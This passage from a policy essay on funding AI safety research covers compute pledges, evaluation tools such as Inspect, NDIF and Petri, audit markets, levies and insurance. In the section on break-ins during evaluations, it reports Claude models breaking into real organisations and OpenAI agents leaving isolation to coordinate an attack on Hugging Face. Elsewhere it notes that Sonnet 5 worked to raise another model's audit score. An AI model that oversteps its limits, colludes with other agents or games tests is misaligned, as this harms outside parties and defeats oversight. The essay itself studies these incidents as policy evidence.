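- SOFAIR, led by University College London, which explores new open-source designs for AI.
- Imperial College London, whose projects include safety engineering and robotics.

Nvidia will pay for time on machines in Britain, at British cloud companies in its partner programme, rather than give researchers chips. It had not yet chosen these companies or agreed commercial terms when it announced the pledge, and it didn't explain how researchers outside the three groups would apply.

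It also gave no basis for the $250m figure. At $4 per GPU-hour, $50m would buy 12.5 million hours a year, about a quarter of what Isambard-AI can supply. At $2, it would buy 25 million, or about half. If Nvidia valued the gift at the list price of $4 but paid the cloud companies a bulk rate of $2.50, the gift would cost it $31m a year. The cloud companies would probably spend some of that on more Nvidia chips.

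The benefit to researchers could be smaller still. A university that has enough computing time but can't afford an engineer would prefer $31m in cash to $50m in GPU-hours. If Nvidia credits each hour at the 2026 price for all five years while market prices fall, the gift will also buy less each year than the same amount of cash. A government that counts such a gift towards a funding target should therefore record the number and type of GPU-hours researchers receive, and what they would have paid for them.

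The pledge is private money, but it affects the case for public funding. Nvidia has a commercial reason to support this research, because companies will buy more computing if they trust AI agents. Some of the research will use Nvidia's software for running agents securely. The company had earlier promised $30m in computing and software to the American pilot. If chip companies will fund this work anyway, public money may do more good in areas that don't help sell chips.

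### Chips that prove how their owners use them

One candidate for funding is hardware that would let a government check what a company is doing with its chips. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit describes how inspectors could enforce an agreed limit on the size of training runs. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model parameters in its memory. The developer would keep a log of its training, including the data and intermediate copies of the model. Inspectors would collect fingerprints from a sample of chips, repeat short parts of the training, and check that the results matched the log. To hide a large run, a developer would have to keep thousands of chips away from the inspectors or forge a convincing record.

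Chips that report on the customer are a good candidate for public funding because the customer gains little from them. The main benefit goes to governments and to rival companies that want assurance that everyone is obeying the same rule. If only one manufacturer added the feature, it might lose sales. By contrast, customers will pay for chips that keep their data private or let them confirm which software is running, and manufacturers already sell both features.

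The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) sets aside £18m for research on a related problem, hardware security, and names memory security as an example. It also promotes CHERI, a British design that builds memory protection into the processor. In an ordinary processor, a programming error can let an attacker read or change memory that the program should never touch. CHERI attaches limits to each memory reference, and the processor blocks any access outside them.

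Such protection could make it harder to steal a model or tamper with an inspector's fingerprints, but it wouldn't show what a chip's owner had trained. The plan's description of the £18m programme doesn't mention showing what was trained as a purpose. Developing a chip that proves how its owner uses it would require further work on secure record-keeping, and governments would have to agree on who could read the records.

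### Britain's advance commitment to buy chips

The same plan includes a £150m advance market commitment, raised from £100m, for new inference chips, which run trained models. The UK government says the commitment is binding and the chips must outperform the best current hardware. The government will install the successful chips in AIRR and plans to spend another £250m on specialised chips later.

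The government planned to award the £150m in summer 2026, but it does not appear to have announced a winner by mid-October. DSIT, the British technology ministry, expects the chips to be in use in early 2028, according to its *Expression of interest AIRR heterogeneous supercomputer host site selection*. They will form the first phase of a £750m supercomputer that should be fully running by the 2029–30 financial year.

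Cheaper inference would help safety researchers because they often run a model thousands of times to find a rare failure, but it would help every other user just as much. The published terms reward performance and don't require any feature that would make AI safer or easier to inspect. However, under the hardware plan, the government can set security standards for the systems it buys, so a later purchase could require such features.

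The commitment may also reward firms that would have developed their chips without it. Two of the British start-ups that the government hopes will benefit, Fractile and Olix, have together raised more than £320m. Fractile announced £165m of that in May 2026, a month before the plan appeared. The earlier promise of £100m may have encouraged investors, but they didn't need the government to pay for everything.

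### Who captures a compute subsidy

The organisation that receives a subsidy doesn't necessarily keep the benefit. If a government gives researchers vouchers for cloud time when cloud companies have no spare chips, the companies can raise their prices. The researchers may then get little more computing than before, or get more only by displacing other customers.

Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, examine a different case, in which a government subsidises the computing that a model developer uses to serve its customers. They describe one developer and two competing firms that sell AI products, such as legal assistants, based on the developer's model. Each firm prepares specialist data and pays the developer to fine-tune the model (train it further) on that data, then pays again each time a consumer uses the product.

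The developer first sets its prices for fine-tuning and for use. The two firms then decide how much data to supply, and finally they set their own prices. If the original model has quality *α* and a firm supplies an amount of data *V*, its product has quality *q* = *α* + *V*. Demand for the first firm's product is

*d*₁ = 1 − *p*₁ − *θ*(*p*₁ − *p*₂) + *q*₁ + *φ*(*q*₁ − *q*₂),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the firms' prices and *θ* and *φ* measure how strongly they compete on price and quality. For each firm, fine-tuning costs the developer *kV*² in computing, and preparing the data costs the firm *hV*². The subsidy pays a fixed share of *kV*².

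The subsidy leads the developer to charge less for fine-tuning. The firms then use more data, which improves their products and benefits consumers. But better products attract more use, so the developer can charge more for each use, and the firms must also spend more on preparing data. Qian and colleagues prove that the developer's profit always rises. The firms' profits fall when the developer's computing cost, *k*, is above a threshold.

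The table below applies their formulas to an example with *θ* = *φ* = 1, *α* = 9, *h* = 0.6 and *k* = 2. These values are illustrative and don't come from real companies.

| | No subsidy | 50% subsidy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Data used by each firm | 1.25 | 2.04 |
| Price of fine-tuning, per unit of data | 2.36 | 1.89 |
| Price of each use | 5.04 | 5.07 |
| Developer's profit | 41.4 | 46.5 |
| Combined profit of the two firms | 9.3 | 8.9 |
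| Benefit to consumers | 17.1 | 21.6 |
| Cost to the government | 0 | 8.3 |

The government spends 8.3 to give consumers 4.5, while the developer gains 5.1 and the two firms lose about 0.4. Qian and colleagues count a subsidy as cost-effective only if consumers gain more than the government spends. They find that this can happen only when *k* + 2*h* is low enough. In the example the limit is about 1.9 and the actual figure is 3.2, so the subsidy fails. If the profits counted too, the total gain would be slightly larger than the cost. (A later passage in the paper recommends subsidies when costs are high, which contradicts its own proof.)

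These results assume that there is only one developer, so no rival forces it to pass on its savings. They also assume that the two firms are identical, that costs rise with the square of the amount of data, that running the finished model costs the developer nothing, and that chips are never in short supply. The economic model leaves out safety, so a better product is only one that consumers want more.

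AIRR differs from the subsidy in the model. The public pays for the computers, and researchers get time on them without paying a developer, so a developer can't respond by raising its prices. Chip companies still profit from selling the machines. The difference is smaller if governments rent computing instead of buying the machines, and DSIT's *AIRR Expansion AI Cloud Compute* says part of AIRR's expansion will come from the cloud. If researchers spent public money on a frontier developer's own fine-tuning service, the model would describe that spending fairly well.

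A subsidy for hardware can also go straight to a developer. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to extend the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit, a 35% tax credit for chip factories, to AI data centres, servers and electrical equipment. If all the spending on a $10bn data centre qualified, the credit would be worth $3.5bn, 350 times the yearly allocation of the American government's AI testing centre. OpenAI argued that a wider credit would lower the cost of capital and attract private investment. The request was for help building more computing capacity, and the credit does not require that any of that capacity go to safety research. Cheaper computing might also intensify the race between developers.

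### Whether people are scarcer than machines

Some critics think that governments are subsidising the wrong input because there are too few skilled researchers to use the machines. The best-known evidence is *The Main Resource Is the Human* (2023), a survey by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Musser and colleagues asked more than 400 AI researchers in universities and companies about their computing needs and what held back their work. They concluded that computing power was not the main constraint for most respondents. Respondents were more inclined to spend extra money on hiring people than on computing time. The heaviest users of computing power were the most worried about not having enough of it.

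That last finding helps explain how both sides could be right. A researcher who can't get 100 chips will usually choose a question that needs only two, and may then truthfully report having enough. The survey would miss projects that nobody attempted. It also covered AI researchers in general, and the answers predate most of the recent growth in the size and cost of models.

A smaller survey, *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), gives a different impression. Khandelwal and colleagues asked 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions about their computing resources, and about two-thirds rated their satisfaction at three or lower on a five-point scale. Researchers frustrated with their equipment may have been more likely to reply, and the questions didn't include a choice between machines and staff. Neither survey focused on safety researchers, so neither is enough to decide how to divide a safety budget.

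AIRR's rules do not address the shortage of people. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* states that Gateway awards come with no funding, so a successful applicant must already have money for salaries. An established university group may have it, but a new safety group may not. Nvidia values its yearly gift at $50m, which would pay for 250 researchers if each cost $200,000 a year to employ. They would still need computers, so a sensible programme would award salaries and compute together. For example, the Alignment Project's cash grants could come with a guaranteed allocation on AIRR.

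AI agents may weaken the objection because they can use computing power to do research, as they did in Anthropic's experiments. If such results hold for less well-defined problems, a small team with a large computing budget could do work that once needed many more people. But those agents ran on Claude, so a team using them would pay part of its budget to a frontier developer.

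## The case for funding interpretability tools and evaluation

The main economic argument for public funding of interpretability tools and evaluation is that thousands of researchers can use the same software at once, and an extra copy costs almost nothing. An hour of computing time, by contrast, serves only one project. Supporters also argue that people have more reason to trust a test when the company whose model it measures doesn't own it, and that regulators will need more qualified assessors than exist today.

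### Why researchers build the same tools many times

Suppose 50 research groups need a program for testing models. A good one would cost £2m to build and be worth £200,000 to each group, or £10m in total. No group will pay £2m for something worth £200,000 to it, so each writes a rough version for £100,000. Together they spend £5m on 50 programs whose results are hard to compare. A government could build one good program for £2m and give it to all of them.

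A software company could also build the program and charge each group £60,000, which would bring in £3m. But any price shuts out groups that can't afford it, even though serving them would cost the company almost nothing. Evaluators also want to read and change the code before they rely on it, which is easier if the code is open. Public money is therefore most useful for tools that many people need but most of them can't afford. If only five rich companies want a tool, somebody will probably sell it to them.

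A developer that owns a test can choose questions its model answers well, change the scoring, or stop publishing the results. Even an honest developer will struggle to convince a regulator that it has done none of these things. An outside owner doesn't have that conflict of interest, though it may have others.

Assessors are scarce partly because of timing. A legislature can pass an audit requirement in a few months, but it takes longer to train people who can tell whether a model would help someone carry out a cyberattack. Few companies will train them before there are customers for the audits.

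### The National Deep Inference Fabric

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) lets researchers run experiments inside large models without owning the chips. Northeastern University in Boston leads the project, and the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a $9m grant for it. By August 2025 NSF had committed $6.2m, according to HigherGov, a database of government awards. The project runs from May 2024 to April 2028, so the full grant averages $2.25m a year.

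NDIF's full cost is higher, because it also uses chips at a national supercomputing centre in Illinois. NCSA's *NSF Awards Additional $9.8 Million for Delta, DeltaAI* describes separate funding for the centre's machines. Many other projects share them, so only part of that sum should count towards NDIF's cost.

Interpretability researchers usually insert their own code between the steps of a model's calculation. They might record what certain neurons do, or change them and see how the answer changes. With a very large model, they must first obtain the chips and divide the model between them. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, describe a way to leave that engineering to somebody else:

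1. The researcher writes ordinary Python code on a laptop, specifying which values inside the model to record or change. The project's open-source software, NNsight, converts the code into an "intervention graph", which lists the operations and the points where they connect to the model.
2. NNsight sends the graph to NDIF, which has already loaded the model. If the model occupies many chips, each one receives the whole graph.
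3. NDIF runs the model and carries out the researcher's operations between the model's own steps.
4. NDIF returns only the values that the researcher asked to save.

The model's own calculation is also a graph, made up of operations and the values that pass between them. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call the connections that carry values out of this graph "getters" and those that carry new values back in "setters". The combined graph must not contain a loop, so a researcher can use a value from layer 10 to change layer 20, but not to change layer 5 in the same run, because the value in layer 10 depends on layer 5's output.

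In one example, the experiment sets three neurons in a small Llama model to a high value while the model continues the phrase "The truth is the". The model then produces "lie" instead of "truth". The researcher can develop the experiment on a small model and then send it to NDIF by changing one setting.

Sharing a loaded model saves a lot of hardware. If twenty groups each loaded their own copy of a 400-billion-parameter model, at nine chips per copy, they would need at least 180 chips. NDIF could serve them all from a single copy, although the groups would sometimes have to wait for one another. Anthropic built a comparable system, Garçon, but kept it for its own staff. Garçon also needs a separate copy of the model for each user, because it can't safely run several people's code on the same copy.

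Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed their system, NDIF, on models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. On a researcher's own allocation of chips, bigger models took longer to load. On NDIF, loading took almost no time, but sending the experiment over the network added a roughly constant delay. NDIF was faster overall for models with at least 3 billion parameters, so it offers little to people who study very small ones.

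NDIF's *The Fabric* says the service is free for educational and research users with an American affiliation or collaborator. Anyone can use NNsight on their own machines. NDIF lists 32 papers that used its tools, and its *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* claims more than 100 universities and laboratories and over 1,000 research citations.

These numbers show that researchers find the tools useful, but not how much research depended on the grant. A researcher may cite the project without using it, or use NNsight on a small model that would have run on their own computer. The totals also don't separate safety research from other science. A better measure would be the number of published experiments on models too large for the researchers' own machines.

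Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues have evidence from 184 interpretability papers that such experiments were rare before NDIF. In 60.6% of the papers published since February 2023, the largest open model studied scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets about 25%, even though much better open models already existed. The researchers attribute part of the gap to the difficulty of running large models. That is plausible, but some people study small models because they are easier to understand.

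NDIF's biggest limitation is that it can't give researchers access to the internals of closed models such as Claude. The largest Llama model it offers dates from 2024 and is far behind today's leading systems. *NDIF resilient ecosystem* proposes giving researchers access to the internals of a hosted model without giving them custody of it, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think developers could run NDIF's software while keeping their parameters secret. A government that subsidised a developer could make such access a condition of the subsidy.

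### Inspect

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) makes Inspect, a free program for testing models from the outside. According to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, the institute published the code in May 2024 and uses Inspect for many of its own evaluations.

An Inspect test combines a set of tasks, a procedure for attempting them and a way to score the results. The procedure might give the model a single question, or let it work through many steps with tools such as a command line. UK AISI's *Inspect* describes support for both, and for using another model to grade answers. The program records each attempt, so a researcher can check whether a model solved a problem, cheated, or failed because a tool broke. Evaluators can run the same test on models from different developers. They can also run an agent's code in a "sandbox", an environment meant to isolate it from other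 computers.

There is good evidence that other organisations use Inspect. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception among other things, abandoned its own software after a three-month trial, saying that Inspect had features that would take "months to build ourselves". METR built its cloud testing platform on top of Inspect, and other government bodies use it. More than 240 people have contributed code. UK AISI also lists extensions by outside groups, including tools from Meridian Labs and Transluce for examining test records.

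Apollo's decision to switch to Inspect is stronger evidence than a download count, because switching took effort and Apollo already had an alternative. It shows that public software can save skilled people from duplicating each other's work, but not that the tests are good. A researcher can use Inspect to run a badly designed test on ten models and get precise but misleading scores for all of them. Many tests in its companion library, Inspect Evals, measure coding or general reasoning, and developers can use these to improve capability as well as safety.

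The cost of building Inspect isn't public. DSIT (2025) gives only a total for the whole institute, which was due to fall from £66m to £60m a year after 2025/26. The Treasury later added to it. More is known about the cost of maintaining Inspect Evals, which had over 90 ready-made tests in September 2025 and now has more than 200.

Arcadia Impact, which maintains the library, estimated in September 2025 that it had delivered about £110,000 of work since January under contracts with the institute. It expected another £53,000 for September to November. At that rate, a year of maintenance would cost £212,000, about 0.3% of the institute's budget.

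Even so, Arcadia Impact struggled to get the money. It asked to expand from the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff to 3, but budget constraints and a new requirement to pay value-added tax from the contract left it with 1.2. It calculated that it needed at least 68 hours of engineering time to answer most bug reports and proposed changes promptly, but would have fewer than 45. Private donors covered the $50,000 it requested to fill the gap. One of them, Marius Hobbhahn, thought a large funder should provide hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars.

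Arcadia Impact asked users about the library and received detailed answers from six people at the British institute and two at its American counterpart. Some tests crashed. Others failed without warning, for example because the model's tools were set up incorrectly or because nobody had noticed the model cheating. Users therefore rechecked the tests themselves, which wasted some of the time a shared library should save.

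Academic researchers usually write a test to publish a paper and have little reason to maintain the test afterwards. New models and changes to other software can break it. A government that wants a reliable library of tests therefore needs to budget for maintenance every year, though this is harder for a minister to announce than a new tool.

### Tools that developers give away

Developers sometimes release useful tools without a subsidy. In 2024 Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks down a model's internal activity into simpler parts, some of which correspond to concepts people can recognise. Training these networks for every layer of a large model takes a lot of compute, so outside researchers benefit from getting them already trained.

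One example from evaluation is Anthropic's Petri, the auditing tool from the Sonnet 5 experiment, which uses one AI model to run the audit and another to score the results. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a first trial on 14 leading models, starting from 111 written instructions. Anthropic has since used Petri on each new Claude model, and Britain's AI Security Institute made it a major part of its tests for whether models sabotage AI research.

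Companies benefit from releasing such tools. Gemma Scope encourages outsiders to study Google's models, and Google can use what they learn. Anthropic gets suggestions and bug reports from other testers who use Petri. So public money that only paid for these releases would add little.

A company still decides which models its tools cover and how long it supports those tools. Researchers can't use Gemma Scope to study the internals of Claude or GPT, and Google could stop updating it. A government could fund similar tools for open models made by other companies, or pay a non-profit to maintain tools that a developer has abandoned.

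In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit founded by Inspect's creator, J. J. Allaire. Anthropic wanted people to see the results as "neutral and credible". The transfer is notable support for the argument about ownership because it came from a developer that already controlled the test.

Even if a test has an independent owner, developers can still train on it. Sonnet 5 worked to raise another model's score on a Petri audit, and a developer could do the same with any public test. The score would then be a poorer guide to the model's behaviour elsewhere. Evaluators therefore need a supply of new or private tests as well as open software for running them.

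### Where good tests are scarce

METR estimates the length of the tasks AI agents can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. In 2026, only 5 of its 228 tasks were long enough to measure the strongest models. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

Five tasks give very little information about a model's success rate. If it completed three of them, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on similar tasks would be about 15% to 95%. If it completed 60 out of 100, the interval would be about 50% to 70%.

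Adding 95 tasks would be expensive because people, as well as models, have to attempt them. If three experts each spent 40 hours on a task at $100 an hour, one task would cost $12,000 and 95 would cost about $1.1m, excluding design costs. The tasks could also go out of date quickly. If the length of task that models can handle doubled every four months, models could handle tasks four times as long as today's limit within eight months.

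METR was not short of money for a small research group. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17m from philanthropists, out of $38m for a joint project with RAND, an American research organisation. Even so, its tests could not keep up with the models. This is a good argument for more funding, although money alone may not produce enough people who can design long, realistic tasks.

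Many existing tests are also less reliable than they look. In 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming test, choosing problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, so a model that solved all 500 correctly might have scored only 84%. Some of the problems were also in leading models' training data. OpenAI found many faulty problems in another widely used coding test.

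These tests measure coding ability rather than safety, but evaluators use such scores to judge whether a model is capable enough to be dangerous. Researchers and companies relied on SWE-bench Verified for a long time before a developer paid for this check. A public body could pay people to check important tests before they become popular, and to replace them once models have seen the answers. Companies have less reason to do this for a test their competitors use for free.

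### Laws that create customers

Legislators can increase the supply of evaluation without subsidising it. If a law requires developers to have audits, they must pay someone to do them, and the prospect of that income gives firms a reason to train assessors. Illinois's SB 315 takes this approach by requiring frontier developers to have audits from 2028.

California's approach includes a registry of AI auditors, which can help customers find an auditor and help officials keep track of the profession. A registry alone does not make anyone buy an audit, so it works best alongside a duty like the one in Illinois.

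In the White House accord of September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to have internal controls and an outside auditor, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so an evaluation firm deciding whether to hire 20 people for several years can't count on a customer that may leave it next year.

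techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* reports that some investors also ask for evidence of assurance (checks that an AI system works properly and is trustworthy) before they invest in a company. Insurers consider it when they decide what to cover, and buyers are starting to include it in contracts. techUK represents technology companies, some of which sell assurance, so it has an interest in describing demand as strong.

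The market for auditing frontier developers will still be small because there are few of them. If all six companies in the accord each paid $5m a year, auditors would earn $30m a year in total, enough to employ 100 people at a full cost of $300,000 each. That might cover the audits, but it would leave auditors little to spend on inventing better tests, and they would have less reason to do so if competitors could copy the tests.

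The law may also create demand for the wrong skills. An auditor can read records and interview staff to check whether a company followed its written safety policy. Finding out whether a model can deceive its operators requires experiments, which the auditor may not know how to run. Unless the law specifies the tests, a developer has a reason to choose the cheaper form of audit.

### Whether the market still needs public start-up money

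Britain already has a sizeable AI assurance market. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies with about 12,500 workers, which added £1.01bn to the economy in 2024. It forecasts that this contribution will exceed £18.8bn by 2035 if the barriers to wider use of AI are removed. But independent firms make up a fairly small part of the market, and most businesses need help with ordinary problems such as bias and legal compliance. These totals don't measure how many people could test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities.

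The roadmap gives reasons to doubt the quality of what customers already buy. It cites a World Privacy Forum report that found up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. Some assurance workers hold certificates, but none of these come from a body accredited by the national accreditation service. If customers can't tell careful firms from careless ones, they will tend to choose the cheapest, and the careful firms may lose business.

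DSIT considered three remedies: certifying individual assessors, certifying the procedures that firms use, and accrediting the firms themselves. It decided to begin with individuals because best practice was still changing and the market was too immature for the other two. Certifying procedures can also be slow. Under an international scheme for cybersecurity products, certification took six months to a year on average.

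The government has asked a group of professional bodies and other organisations to write a code of ethics, define the skills that assessors need, and set out what information customers should give assessors. DSIT had earlier promised an online platform to increase demand for assurance by helping businesses understand it. It also plans to spend £11m, about 1% of what the assurance industry adds to the economy in a year, on an AI Assurance Innovation Fund.

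The OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) listed the fund as active in July 2026. The fund is meant to support research, prototypes and trials of new methods, especially for highly capable systems. But it also focuses on eight industries the government wants to grow, and the OECD classifies it as support for business adoption of AI. If the fund mostly helps companies adopt AI faster, it will do less for research on severe risks.

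Public start-up money is easiest to justify for things that every firm can use, such as training materials, methods of measurement and secure test facilities. No firm would earn enough from these to cover their cost. An assurance firm that wants to build a product for banks should be able to raise private investment, since banks can pay for it. The case is less clear for firms that hope to audit frontier developers. They have to hire staff before the Illinois duty starts in 2028, but investors may lend them the money if they trust the state not to delay or weaken the law.

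A government could therefore offer grants for assessor training until the duty takes effect and then stop. If the audit firms still couldn't survive, they would either be charging too little or have too few customers. Permanent subsidies would hide the low prices by letting rich developers pay less than their audits cost.

### Who evaluators depend on

Even an evaluator that owns its test needs the developer's permission to examine a model before release. It may also need internal records or a version of the model without the usual safeguards. British assurance firms told DSIT that lack of information was a barrier to their work. Their customers worry about revealing commercial secrets, and some fear that sharing too much will make their systems less secure.

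A developer can influence evaluators without threatening anybody, by giving early access only to those it finds easy to work with. Others will notice, and evaluators may then soften the language in their reports or agree not to publish some results.

Income from customers creates the same pressure. A firm with five equally large customers loses a fifth of its revenue if a harsh report drives one away, and that customer can hire a competing firm. Laws that require audits may make this worse at first, because they give a few wealthy developers most of the spending power in a new industry.

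Philanthropic or public funding lets an evaluator work without charging the developer. It doesn't provide access to the developer's models, and a public funder can have its own favourites. Arcadia Impact kept some engineering time free for urgent requests from "high-profile users", even when it was too short of staff to deal with ordinary bug reports promptly. This was sensible if a government needed to test a model before release, but it shows how a subsidised supplier can put its most important users ahead of independent researchers.

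Evaluators and developers also hire from the same small group of people. One engineer on Inspect Evals planned to work for Anthropic as a contractor at the same time. There is no sign that this affected the library, and his knowledge of a developer's needs may have helped. A rule against all such connections would exclude many of the people who can do the work.

A regulator could reduce auditors' conflict of interest by collecting a fee from every developer and choosing the auditors itself. It could also give auditors a legal right to the access they need, with penalties for leaking secrets. Auditors would then have less reason to please the companies they test, but more reason to please the regulator.

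### Break-ins during evaluations

Events in July 2026 raised doubts about whether some evaluators could run dangerous tests safely. Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests dated back to April. Mythos 5 also published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

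In a cybersecurity test, a model tries to attack computers set up by the evaluator, who must make sure the model can't reach anyone else's. This is a basic part of the job, so the three break-ins count seriously against the outside suppliers involved. Anthropic was also responsible for checking tests of its own models, and it later halted external cybersecurity evaluations. Nobody can calculate a failure rate without knowing how many tests the suppliers ran.

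That same month, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during another cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to understand how the test would score them.

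METR's investigation shows that an outside evaluator can do useful work, but the incidents also weaken the assumption that independent suppliers will be safe. OpenAI and Anthropic have been involved in tests that escaped their limits despite their resources, so smaller organisations will probably need help to avoid the same mistakes. The AI Security Institute has published its methods for isolating models and some of the software, so other evaluators don't have to start from scratch. Governments could pay for secure facilities based on these methods and require suppliers to pass an inspection before they run risky tests with public money.

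## The case for funding neither developers nor suppliers

If a government pays for secure test facilities, taxpayers cover part of the cost of a danger that AI companies create. Some critics want the companies to pay instead, through regulation, lawsuits, compulsory insurance or a special tax. Others accept the need for public money but would give it to independent researchers rather than to developers or suppliers. A government could do both by taxing developers and spending the proceeds on independent research.

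### Why the companies might owe the work

Under the "polluter pays" principle in environmental law, a chemical company that poisons a river must pay for the clean-up, and few people would support giving it a grant to stop. By the same reasoning, a developer whose model could help somebody make a pathogen has an obligation to the public to prevent that, and a subsidy would reward the company for meeting it.

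Suppose a safeguard costs $10m and a developer won't install it because customers don't care. The government could probably change the developer's mind with either a $10m grant or the threat of a $15m fine. But the grant costs taxpayers $10m and leaves the developer with $10m more to spend on capability than the threat would. Subsidies also make a dangerous business more profitable, which may attract more companies to it.

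The argument works better for precautions than for research. A developer plausibly owes the public a proper test of its own model before release, but it less clearly owes its competitors a discovery that would make their models safer too. If a law forced one company to pay for that discovery, the others would get it for free. Charging all the developers and paying somebody to do the research would be fairer.

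Some proposals already follow the principle, such as taking back tax benefits from unsafe developers and requiring developers by law to buy audits. Levies and insurance could go further by also raising money for research.

### A levy on AI companies

A corrective tax charges companies for the harm they do to others, which gives them a reason to do less of it. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) lists this as one of three reasons to tax AI, along with sharing AI's costs and gains more fairly and paying for government oversight. It also notes that the US Congress can pass a tax with a simple majority, while many other laws need a larger one to overcome a filibuster.

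American politicians have begun to propose such taxes, though mostly for other purposes. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a one-time tax on the stock of large AI companies to start a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly's proposed fund would support workers, infrastructure and the environment. Virginia's legislators have approved a tax on the electricity that data centres use, apparently the first of its kind in the United States.

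Even a small levy could pay for a lot of safety research. If frontier developers had a combined revenue of $100bn, a levy of 0.1% would raise $100m a year. That is more than the $84m that the Institute for Progress thinks the American testing centre needs.

A levy that makes developers more careful is harder to design. Under a flat levy on revenue, a company pays the same amount whether or not it tests its models properly. A tax on electricity encourages companies to save electricity or move their computing abroad. Trout similarly criticises the American fund for oil spills, which gets most of its income from a fixed tax on each barrel. He thinks such a fund does nothing to prevent accidents and makes sense only alongside strict regulation. A levy that rose with the danger of a company's models would be better, but officials would have to measure that danger.

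### What insurers would fund

Trout prefers compulsory insurance because insurers that expect to pay for accidents have a reason to prevent them. They can inspect customers, charge careless ones more, or refuse to cover those that ignore safety conditions. They can also do research themselves. American car insurers, for example, developed crash tests long before the federal road safety agency did.

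Existing insurance policies don't cover the worst AI risks. They exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they pay too little per claim to cover a catastrophe. Trout would make the few leading developers buy at least about $2bn of cover for specific catastrophes. He would not let them use "captives", subsidiaries that insure only their parent, because a captive would do little to change its parent's behaviour.

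After talking to insurers, he expects a few of them to offer cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, at a yearly price of 6% to 10% of the maximum payout. He thinks they would refuse to cover much more than $500m. He therefore wants developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If the developers failed to agree, the government would force insurance companies to share the risk between them.

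An insurer that covered every developer would have more reason to fund research than any one developer. Suppose a study costs $10m and reduces expected accident costs at each of five developers by $3m. No developer would pay for it alone, but an insurer covering all five would save $15m. Trout cites evidence that insurers with a monopoly invest more in preventing losses.

Insurance premiums could raise a substantial amount for research. At a 6% premium, $2bn of cover would cost each of the five developers $120m a year, or $600m in total. If the insurer kept most of this for claims but spent 5% on research, that would provide $30m a year, three times the American testing centre's yearly allocation. A mutual would probably charge less, though.

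Trout expects insurers to support research on controlling untrustworthy AI agents, tests for dangerous capabilities and possibly interpretability, which could reduce claims from products that developers already sell. He does not expect insurers to fund entirely new ways of building AI that have no bearing on those products, such as attempts to design systems whose safety researchers can prove mathematically. An insurer might spend money on this for many years while its customers went on selling language models. Trout thinks public grants remain essential for such exploratory research.

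The limit on payouts also weakens an insurer's incentive to fund safety research. Suppose a study would reduce the chance of a $100bn catastrophe at one developer by 0.1 percentage points. The study is worth $100m to society, but an insurer that would pay out at most $2bn saves only $2m on average. Trout has suggested that the government could charge developers for insuring the damage above the commercial limit and spend the proceeds on safety. But the price would depend on a probability that nobody knows. A fair premium for $98bn of extra cover would be $490m a year if the annual chance of catastrophe were 0.5%, and $49m if it were 0.05%.

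Liability rules also affect whether an insurer would want to invent better safeguards. If courts hold a company liable only when it has been less careful than the rest of its industry, a better safeguard can raise the standard for every developer, so an insurer that covers all of them may prefer not to invent it. Trout thinks insurance would work better if developers were liable for the harm they caused, however careful they had been.

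Trout's main precedent, nuclear power, gives mixed evidence. American plant operators already had liability insurance when the Three Mile Island accident happened. The mutual they formed afterwards requires its customers to join the industry's inspection institute and uses the inspections to set prices. Trout takes this as a sign that mutuals work better than ordinary insurers. That may be right, but the accident itself would have made the operators more careful under any insurer.

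### The Alignment Project

Independent researchers can work on ideas that no company plans to sell, and they can publish findings that embarrass a developer. The Alignment Project, which Britain's AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with over £15m, is one of the largest funds for this kind of work. In *Our priority research areas*, the institute asks applicants to address either how to stop AI systems from doing things that threaten collective security, even if the systems try to, or how to design systems that don't try.

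By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27m. Its public funders include British, Canadian and Australian bodies, and its philanthropic funders include Schmidt Sciences. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also contribute.

According to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff first judged them on relevance, feasibility, innovation, the team's ability and whether anyone could act on the results. They chose 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 projects received grants. The timetable in the institute's *How to apply* allowed only a week between the deadline and the first-stage results, which is very little time to judge so many applications.

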